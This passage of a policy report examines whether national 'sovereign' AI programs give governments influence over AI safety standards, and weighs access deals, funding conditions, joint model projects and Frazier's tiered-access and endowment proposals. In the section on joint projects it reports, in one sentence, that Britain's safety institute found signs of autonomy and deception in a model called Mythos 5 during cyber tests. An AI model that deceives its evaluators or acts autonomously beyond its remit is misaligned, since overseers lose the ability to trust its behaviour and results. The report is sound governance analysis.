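| United States | Hosts frontier developers | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | LLM-jp and others | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | None of comparable size | 0 | 2 |
| France | Stake in Mistral | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | National contest | 0 | 1 |
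| European Union | OpenEuroLLM | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | Support for Cohere | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | None of comparable size | 0 | 0 |

Having a national model doesn't predict whether a country ran the tests. Britain ran models in all three tests and Australia in two, while Canada, which helps pay for Cohere's computing, ran none. Canada translated prompts, checked answers and wrote analyses for Cantonese and Farsi. It may have chosen that role, but the published reports don't explain how the members divided the work.

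Only one clear contribution came from a team that builds a national model. Japan's National Institute of Informatics, which trained the 172-billion-parameter model LLM-jp-3, had written a set of safety questions called AnswerCarefully. The second test used 48 of them, which made up about 7 percent of all its prompts and a third of its privacy prompts. Teams that train their own models have a reason to write such questions because they need to teach the models what to refuse, but writing them doesn't require training a model that large.

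France's Mistral was involved only because the institutes tested its model. Singapore contributed through its safety institute and Moonshot, and neither of the two reports lists SEA-LION data among its test sets. South Korea's institute studied whether an agent's safety changed with the model's size or with a setting that makes its answers more random. The setting made no significant difference, and larger models were usually safer. The study was useful, but it used other developers' models and took place just as South Korea's national contest was beginning.

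### Whose contributions reached the standards

The Japanese questions became part of a shared test, and Singapore published the full set of prompts online for reuse. This is real influence, but only over a small part of one exercise.

Singapore has influenced the companies that build frontier models. Several of them belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes safety advice. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It cites joint testing led by Singapore when it explains that safety training can be less effective in languages other than English. That testing began with questions about crime and privacy, and it has helped make the case for testing severe risks in more languages. Although Singapore has a sovereign model, the companies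 are citing the work of its safety institute.

The network's own standard has a more American origin. By July 2026 its members had completed their first guidance document, which advises outside testers on choosing benchmarks, drawing out a model's full abilities and making results comparable. According to UK AISI, the document builds mainly on guidance from the US standards agency, NIST. In February, NIST's AI center, CAISI (2026), had said that the members' preliminary consensus reflected many of its own efforts and that it would keep advocating for American interests. CAISI has an obvious reason to overstate its role, but UK AISI's account is consistent with CAISI's.

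The safety institutes of Singapore, Canada and France each published a paper on a question the network had left open. Singapore wrote about testing whole AI systems instead of only models, Canada about how much evaluators should disclose, and France about what to test first when money and time are short.

India influenced the New Delhi declaration by hosting the summit. The text includes the phrase "respecting national sovereignty" and takes note of a voluntary charter on spreading access to AI, both of which suit a country that builds its own models. It's hard to say how much India's models contributed to that influence, because a host can shape a declaration without having models of its own.

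### Influence without a model, and models without influence

The strongest objection to the claim is that many countries have a model program but don't belong to the network of safety institutes. Thirteen governments or unions sponsor the main programs. Seven belong to the network, but India, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland, Kazakhstan and Chile don't. The institutes tested models in Hindi and Telugu without an Indian member, even though India backs 20 model proposals and has more sovereign AI projects than any other country.

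A country can have a say in safety standards without a large model program, and Kenya is the best example. It belongs to the network, and for the third test it wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. These made up about an eighth of all the fraud tasks, so Kenya helped decide what the network would count as a danger. Peru also has no large model program but helped negotiate the Council of Europe's convention, while India, despite its many projects, did not help negotiate it.

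The timing doesn't fit the claim well either. South Korea was in the network before its national contest began in June 2025, and the EU was a member before OpenEuroLLM started. Switzerland won the 2027 summit after building Apertus, a mid-sized language model, but Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) reports that President Guy Parmelin promoted Geneva as "the epicentre of multilateralism". Geneva's role in diplomacy probably helped Switzerland more than Apertus did.

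National programs could still have a more modest effect, because engineers who have trained a model can also test one, and a government with its own chips doesn't have to borrow someone else's. Adan and colleagues distinguish between deciding what to test and controlling the computers and model access needed to test it. Kenya had some say in what to test but little control over the computers and model access. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules, and nothing in the public record gives Kenya the right to repeat the test. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no documented computing of its own.

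Adan and colleagues found the same pattern in twelve African evaluation projects. Teams that designed an evaluation but depended on others for computing were never rated more than partly independent. Lelapa AI in South Africa got that rating even though it trained its own small language model, because it relied on free computing credits that Microsoft could withdraw. Sunbird AI in Uganda got the highest rating with a grant that paid for about 20 hours on powerful chips. The link between computing and independence is partly true by definition, since the ratings count the ability to run tests as part of independence. The findings still suggest that a poor country could become a serious tester for a tiny fraction of the cost of a national model.

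Hardware isn't always the obstacle, though. In one of the twelve projects, a team in Barcelona tested a system for reading pregnancy scans from five African countries. It needed only one consumer graphics card, but the African hospitals just supplied the scans and lacked the expertise and authority to run the study. A sovereign program might fix that by training local researchers, but not by buying chips alone.

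A ministry that mainly wants a say in safety standards should probably fund a safety institute before a national model. Building a model can give a government experience and perhaps some bargaining power, but these forums' records contain no evidence that any government gained a seat because it had a model.

### How poorer countries' priorities lose out

Okolo and Raji explain why the same few countries keep setting the rules. They use "Global Majority" to mean economically marginalized countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. These countries have few advanced chips, and many of their best researchers move abroad. American and Chinese companies therefore build the models that everyone else uses, and their technical choices become unofficial standards. Western governments then write rules for those models, and other countries often see an agreement only once it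 is ready to sign.

The African Union's 2024 AI strategy shows most clearly which concerns get lost. It describes four groups of risks: environmental harm, including electronic waste and data centers' demand for water; bias and misuse of personal data; unemployment and unequal access to AI; and harm to African values, such as the loss of local knowledge and cultural identity. A company could follow an excellent frontier safety framework and still do nothing about most of these.

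Okolo and Raji want these countries involved from the first draft, and see national and regional AI strategies as a promising way to achieve this. In April 2025, 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed a joint declaration on AI, which could give them more influence than they would have alone. This approach relies more on coordination than on national models, although Okolo and Raji also point to India's growing AI capabilities as a challenge to the established powers.

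Their account gives better evidence of which countries were absent than of what those countries would have changed. The five Latin American states that negotiated the convention would be a good test. If historians could trace specific articles to Uruguay or Peru, the case for early involvement would be much stronger.

A summit hosted by a developing country doesn't automatically solve the problem either. Only 12 of the 87 countries on India's list of endorsers are African. In *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), CIPESA, a digital policy group in Uganda, calls the event a missed opportunity for Africa to be heard and recommends that African governments use the African Union's strategy to agree on common negotiating positions. In *The Politics of Inevitability*, Schoemaker (2026) writes that governments with little capacity end up choosing between approaches led by the United States, China or the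 UN instead of shaping their own.

### Would wider participation crowd out severe risk?

People who worry about severe harm from AI have reason to be uneasy about more inclusive meetings. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) describes most developing countries' strategies as focused on development. If more governments with those priorities help set the agenda, the meetings may spend less time on rare but catastrophic risks.

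The New Delhi summit is consistent with this concern. Michael Froman of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that the summit put fair access, climate and inclusive growth ahead of frontier models, according to a summary in UDLAP's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*.

But rich countries were moving away from safety too. France had already given the 2025 summit a more commercial focus. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced. The network is small and mostly wealthy, so the number of poorer countries involved can't explain the change. The new name shows that the members preferred to avoid the word "safety", but it doesn't prove that they care less about severe harm.

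The UN's experience also counts against the worry. Its panel has members from every region, yet it warned in its first report that safeguards can't keep up with AI's growing capabilities, according to IISD (2026). Governments heard that warning at the most inclusive AI meeting so far. But the panel's members are independent scientists, and governments may still prefer to talk about growth.

The joint tests suggest that work on either agenda can help the other. Kenya's fraud tasks were part of the same exercise as Britain's cybersecurity tests, and Kenyan staff helped analyze the results of both. An attacker in London could also use free software to translate a dangerous request into Telugu, so better testing in Telugu protects Britain as well as India.

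The competition is harder to avoid at a two-day summit, where ministers have time for only a few subjects. The Swiss government has two priorities for Geneva, prosperity for all and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The second is broad enough to include severe risks, but the organizers haven't yet said that they will be covered.

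## Can access deals, funding terms or joint projects tie sovereignty to safety?

Attaching safety terms to public funding looks like the most practical option, because a government that pays for a model can set conditions without waiting for another country to agree. Deals that give countries access to American frontier models in return for safety duties could achieve more, but few governments have reason to trust that the access would last. A joint laboratory run by middle powers might replace several weaker programs or just add a competitor at the frontier.

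| Proposal | Who gains | Who could enforce it | Why a government might leave | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access in return for safety duties | Countries that need the best models, and American sellers | The United States, by cutting off access | It stops trusting the supply or finds a good enough substitute | A US-Emirati deal on chips, with security terms |
| Safety terms in public funding | The public at home and abroad | The funder, by holding back money or chips | A test delays its own developer | Funding conditions on data rights and borrowed weights |
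| Joint model project | Countries too small to build alone | The members, by vote or by withdrawing chips | Washington offers it a better deal | Regional projects far below the frontier |
| Tiered access agreements | Countries that face limits on American technology | Inspectors, backed by control over chips | Inspections reach its military work | A proposal by Frazier |
| Public-interest endowments | Users of AI in health, education and similar fields | Trustees under national law | A new government wants the money back | A similar American pilot for researchers |

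### Access in return for safety duties

Even a country content with a modest national model may want the best AI for a few tasks, such as finding weaknesses in the software that runs its power grid. Stanford FSI suggests that the United States could promise its partners lasting access to frontier models in return for accepting safety and security duties. A partner with its own developer might agree to test new models for dangerous abilities, protect their weights and report incidents.

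The experts at the June workshop saw three obstacles: weak trust in American promises, unequal leverage and different views of risk. Trust is probably the hardest to fix. According to Consensus Drift's *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, the June export order reportedly cut off even Britain's AI safety institute while it was evaluating the models. A partner would find it hard to take safety duties seriously if Washington could interrupt the safety testing.

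Britain had a similar experience. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute did. About two weeks later, the administration had dropped its request that the companies hold back unreleased models, according to a Telegraph story carried by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal helps joint testing, but a government planning ten years of public services can't rely on a policy that changes this quickly.

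Consensus Drift finds three conflicting positions within the US administration. The White House science office tells other countries to buy American technology and control it at home. The State Department says that trying to own every layer of the technology is a trap. The Commerce Department showed in June that it could cut off foreigners' access. None of them explains what would stop the United States from withdrawing access, so the newsletter calls for assurances that outlast elections. It doesn't ask for a guarantee, since the United States shouldn't have to supply a country that becomes an adversary. An assurance could still require Washington to give written reasons for withdrawing access, show its evidence to the partner's safety institute and, except in emergencies, give advance notice.

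Some countries have much more to bargain with than others. The workshop memo mentions India's data and Brazil's energy, and says it's unclear what countries without such assets could offer. This is unfair to poorer countries, but it may harm safety less than one might expect. South Korea, whose developers are the most likely to approach the frontier, also makes memory chips that American companies need. A country with only a small translation model has less leverage, but its model also needs less testing.

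The third obstacle is that many governments see catastrophic risk as remote. Such a government can still accept safety duties if it gets enough in return. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper by Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026), reports that the United Arab Emirates obtained secure access to American frontier computing by accepting export controls and limits on collaboration with China. A safety deal could work in roughly the same way, although the terms the paper describes concern security and China, not what Emirati models can do. The limits evidently did not prevent an Emirati university from building K2-Think on Alibaba's Qwen, perhaps because downloading an open model does not count as collaboration. A government that signs mainly to get chips will probably do the minimum on safety too, so a deal would have to specify the safety tests.

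G7 leaders came close to discussing such a bargain in June, days after the export order. Diplomats described a possible exemption for a limited number of countries or companies (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*). The leaders ended the summit by pledging closer coordination on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI, while the scheme was still under discussion (techpartner.news, 2026, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*). There has been little sign since that the governments adopted it.

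ICT4Peace (2026) proposes a wider bargain. Binding rules would apply only to systems above a threshold of compute and capability, and would cover only loss of control and the use of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. Countries would cooperate voluntarily on test methods and formats for reporting incidents, and decide everything else themselves. In return, they would get help with adapting open models and pooling regional computing. That help would suit governments that don't want to depend on American servers. It could also spread the capabilities that the binding rules are meant to contain, unless the rules also specified which open models were safe to share.

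Enforcement would be lopsided under any of these deals. The United States could punish a breach by cutting off access, the power that drove other governments toward sovereign AI. Its partners could do little more than stop sending reports. Requiring an outside panel to confirm a breach before any cutoff would make the deal fairer, but the United States would have to give up some control over its exports.

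### The American export program

The United States already has a program that could carry safety terms. It promotes packages of American AI technology to foreign governments and companies, and each package must cover hardware, data, models, security and applications. Groups of companies had submitted 78 applications by July, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). The Commerce Department named the first 33 groups in November, after replacing "AI" in the program's name with "SI", for "Super Intelligence". *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the chosen groups get help from American diplomats, faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. Since November 30, companies have been able to apply for single deals without offering a full package.

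The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) announced that the program would also include partner countries' leading AI companies, to show that American technology builds up domestic industries. The detailed rules in the Federal Register (2026) are more restrictive. A foreign company can supply the model as a "National Champion" only in exceptional cases, and only in packages for its home country. Sarvam could therefore be the National Champion in a package for India but not in one for Kenya. Open-weight models can qualify separately if an American company handles their deployment and support.

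The department won't accept open-weight models developed by companies from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China. That seems to rule out humain-m3, which China's MiniMax built for Saudi Arabia. So Washington is willing to check a model's origin and ownership before promoting a package abroad.

The call for proposals requires much less information about what the model can do. Applicants must describe their privacy and security measures and name the cybersecurity standards they will follow. These measures help keep intruders out of a system, but they don't show whether the model could help a customer attack someone else. The call doesn't mention tests for dangerous abilities, incident reports or a frontier safety framework.

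Adding test results to the application would take little paperwork. The political obstacle is larger, because the White House rejected global governance of AI when it launched its national champions initiative. But a condition the United States sets on its own exports is not global governance, and the administration already imposes several such conditions.

Requiring safety tests in the AI exports program would work only if companies valued their place in the program. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It's Not Too late to Fix the AI Exports Program* against using the program to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. A company that would have made the sale without help could refuse a safety test and lose very little. Faster export reviews are probably the best incentive, since only the government can provide them.

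### Safety terms in public funding

Governments already attach conditions to the money and chips they give developers, and they sometimes enforce them strictly. South Korea dropped Naver Cloud from its national contest for using borrowed model weights, and it scores suppliers of training data on whether they can prove they have rights to it. It could likewise score or disqualify developers based on tests for dangerous abilities. Safety counted for very little in the contest's scoring, though individual grants and computing contracts may contain safety terms that don't appear in a program's public rules.

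A minimal clause could contain five terms:

- Scope: the clause covers any publicly supported model that took more than 10^24 operations to train, including the training of its base model. It also covers smaller models with special training in computer security, biology or chemistry.
- Thresholds: before the main training run, the developer publishes the dangerous abilities it will test for and the results that would stop a release.
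- Testing: an independent body examines the finished model before release. If the weights will be public, it also gets a copy with the refusals removed.
- Incidents: the developer reports serious incidents to the national safety institute within 72 hours, and the institute can share the reports with its counterparts abroad.
- Payment: the funder holds back part of the money or chip time until the tests are finished. If it waives a term, it publishes its reasons.

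The compute figure is debatable. At 10^24 operations, the clause would cover South Korea's A.X K1 but not the first SEA-LION models. Counting the base model's training prevents a government from calling a model small when it has only added some local text to a very capable model it bought. The rule on special training would cover South Korea's planned cybersecurity model regardless of its size.

Testing would be cheap compared with the largest programs. One percent of the 4.6 trillion won for South Korea's frontier program is 46 billion won, slightly more than it costs to rent 1,000 B200 chips for six months. The timing is also good, because the ministry has not yet chosen the recipients. A developer that accepts the terms could not later object that the state changed the rules after it had spent its own money.

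A funder's power to require safety tests depends on how much the developer needs its support. A team training on borrowed government chips can't easily leave the deal, whereas an Indian company that rents chips at a discount could give up the discount if the tests cost more than it saved. If the funder also owns shares in the developer, a separate safety institute should decide whether the model has passed, because the funder would lose money by delaying a release.

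Even then, a government could waive the clause when its developer was about to miss an important launch. Other governments couldn't stop it, but if the waiver were published, they would at least know that the developer had skipped the tests. They would have more influence if several funders used the same clause and accepted each other's results, because a developer that skipped the tests would then have to repeat the work in every partner country. This modest form of safety coordination would not require a treaty.

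### Joint projects among middle powers

Existing joint model projects, such as OpenEuroLLM and Latam-GPT, were set up for language and culture, and their budgets could not pay for a frontier model. In November, the Canadian developer Cohere and the IT company HCLTech announced a partnership that also covers Canada and Germany. EconoTimes' *HCLTech and Cohere Plan Sovereign AI Projects in Canada and Germany* (2026) describes planned products for insurers, banks and manufacturers that let customers choose where their data is kept. This is a commercial deal and much less than a shared public laboratory.

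In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey (2026) propose that mid-sized economies build frontier models together, starting with a few countries that share the costs, the access and the main decisions. Sweden, for example, could contribute low-carbon electricity and researchers, while others could bring more chips or specialized data. Members would be sure of access to their own models and have a say in how they were trained and tested. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey consider that say essential because access alone doesn't make a model safe. They cite Britain's safety institute, which in July found alarming signs of autonomy and deception in Mythos 5 during cyber tests.

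Computing power is the main constraint. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 percent and the EU 5 percent. If every country except the United States and China pooled its computing power, the total would be less than a seventh of the American share. Several American companies divide that share and use much of it to serve customers, which narrows the gap. But the pool would also be smaller in practice, because no government would hand over every chip that its hospitals and universities rely on.

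Distributed training might make pooling easier. It lets data centers in different countries work on the same training run, so members wouldn't have to put all their chips, and the power to run them, in one place. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey admit that this doesn't add chips, and that nobody has yet demonstrated the newest techniques at the scale of the largest frontier models.

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that middle powers can't build frontier AI and that trying to is a strategic mistake. Leicht thinks a country that defends itself with weaker AI than its attackers have would be unacceptably vulnerable. By this argument, a joint model that arrived two years late would be a poor substitute for importing a better one. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey would reply that access to an imported model can be withdrawn, as European users of Mythos discovered in June. A country could sensibly import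 models and help build a joint one, but spending on the joint project would be harder to justify each time access to American models improved.

### Why countries may not pool

Suppose a joint model costs 10 units and is worth 3 to each of five countries. If all five share the cost equally, each pays 2 and gains 1. If the members publish the weights, a country that stays out gains the full 3 without paying. The other four can still go ahead, since each would pay 2.5 and gain 0.5. If a second country stays out, the remaining three would each have to pay about 3.3 for something worth 3, so the project collapses. All five would have been better off if they had all paid, but each government had a reason to let the others pay.

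Members could reduce this free riding by keeping the weights to themselves for a year, or by letting only those who paid decide which languages and tasks came first. The delay would also leave time for safety tests, but it would disappoint governments that joined for an open alternative to American and Chinese models.

A "third stack" of shared models and hardware also needs customers, not only builders. Stanford FSI considers it viable only if a coalition agrees on common standards for buying and using AI, so that its members can pool their purchasing power. Each member would have to turn down foreign systems that might be better or cheaper. Washington could also offer individual members attractive deals to keep the coalition from forming.

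Many potential members already work with the United States on chip and mineral supplies. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, in late June, while Washington was still restricting their access to frontier models. In November the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Neither arrangement forbids a joint model, but a government that depends on American chips will think carefully before backing a rival to American technology.

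### Fewer developers or one more at the frontier

Pooling would reduce the number of developers if the members closed their national programs. Five ministries would then have one set of weights to protect and one release decision to make, and they could afford a much better testing team. If the joint model stayed well behind the frontier, pooling would be a fairly clear gain for safety.

A joint project would probably not replace national programs. South Korea is unlikely to abandon a domestic industry it has just voted to fund, and a shared model might still handle smaller languages badly. The joint project would then add another developer and, if it succeeded, give the leading companies another close rival. In the race model, that kind of newcomer makes the race more dangerous.

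The rival's charter would determine whether it was careful. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey hope that a group of democracies would put trustworthiness ahead of short-term competition, but they concede that their partnership would not favor safety by default. Its founders could commit to testing thresholds before the first large training run and let a minority of members block a release. These rules would slow the partnership somewhat, and the members that had paid most would probably object first.

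Distributed training would give members a physical means of enforcement, since each country could switch off the chips on its own territory. A shutdown could stop a reckless training run, but a government could also threaten one to extract concessions on an unrelated issue. A member that left with a copy of the weights could also continue alone with a near-frontier model and no shared rules, so members would have to agree on who holds the weights before the model became worth taking.

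A shared testing laboratory would avoid most of these problems. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* (2026) describes calls in June for such a coalition, possibly led by Canada. One unnamed policy advocate said that staff at leading American AI companies wanted middle powers to "step up to the plate" because they didn't consider their own government reliable. This secondhand account of private conversations is weak evidence of how common the view is. A coalition that tested models instead of building them would cost far less and wouldn't add a competitor. It would need access to the companies' unreleased models, which Britain's institute nearly lost in September.

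### Frazier's two remedies

Frazier proposed tiered access agreements in April 2025 as an alternative to an American rule that sorted countries into three groups and capped chip exports to most of them. That rule required countries to qualify for access, whereas Frazier would make sharing the default and require governments to justify any restriction. At the lowest tier, countries would share basic research facilities and data that isn't sensitive. Countries that accepted more transparency would get more advanced technology.

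Frazier's system resembles the exchange of access for safety duties, but it would bind the supplier more tightly. The Commerce Department would have had to explain its June order to its partners. Technical monitoring and regular inspections would check that everyone kept to the terms, and countries that complied would get preferential access to scarce goods such as advanced chips.

Frazier acknowledges that the agreements would require countries to give up some domestic control. Governments would find inspections hardest to accept, particularly if their developer also works for the army. Exempting military work would make the agreements easier to sign, but a state could then avoid inspection by moving its most dangerous model into a defense ministry. Punishment also works better with chips, which a supplier can stop delivering, than with research or weights, which it can't take back once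 shared. Frazier suggests starting with two closely aligned countries, which could at least test the inspections before anyone shared much.

The public-interest endowments would require less of governments. Each country would set up an independent institution to develop AI for health care, education, climate resilience and economic development, and fund it with a fixed share of the military AI budget, such as 5 percent. Technology companies would add money and computing, and philanthropists could also contribute. Frazier compares the endowments' independence to that of central banks. The closest American precedent is a pilot program that gives researchers computing and other AI resources. A bill in Congress would make the program permanent.

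The endowment is the easiest of Frazier's ideas to start because a country could create it alone, without giving up any sovereignty. It is also easy to abandon, since a government at war or short of money could redirect the 5 percent. The endowment Frazier describes would do little about severe harm, because funding a laboratory that develops good medical AI doesn't stop the defense ministry from training a model to write cyberweapons. It would help more if its founding law reserved part of the money for testing the country's own models, including the military ones.
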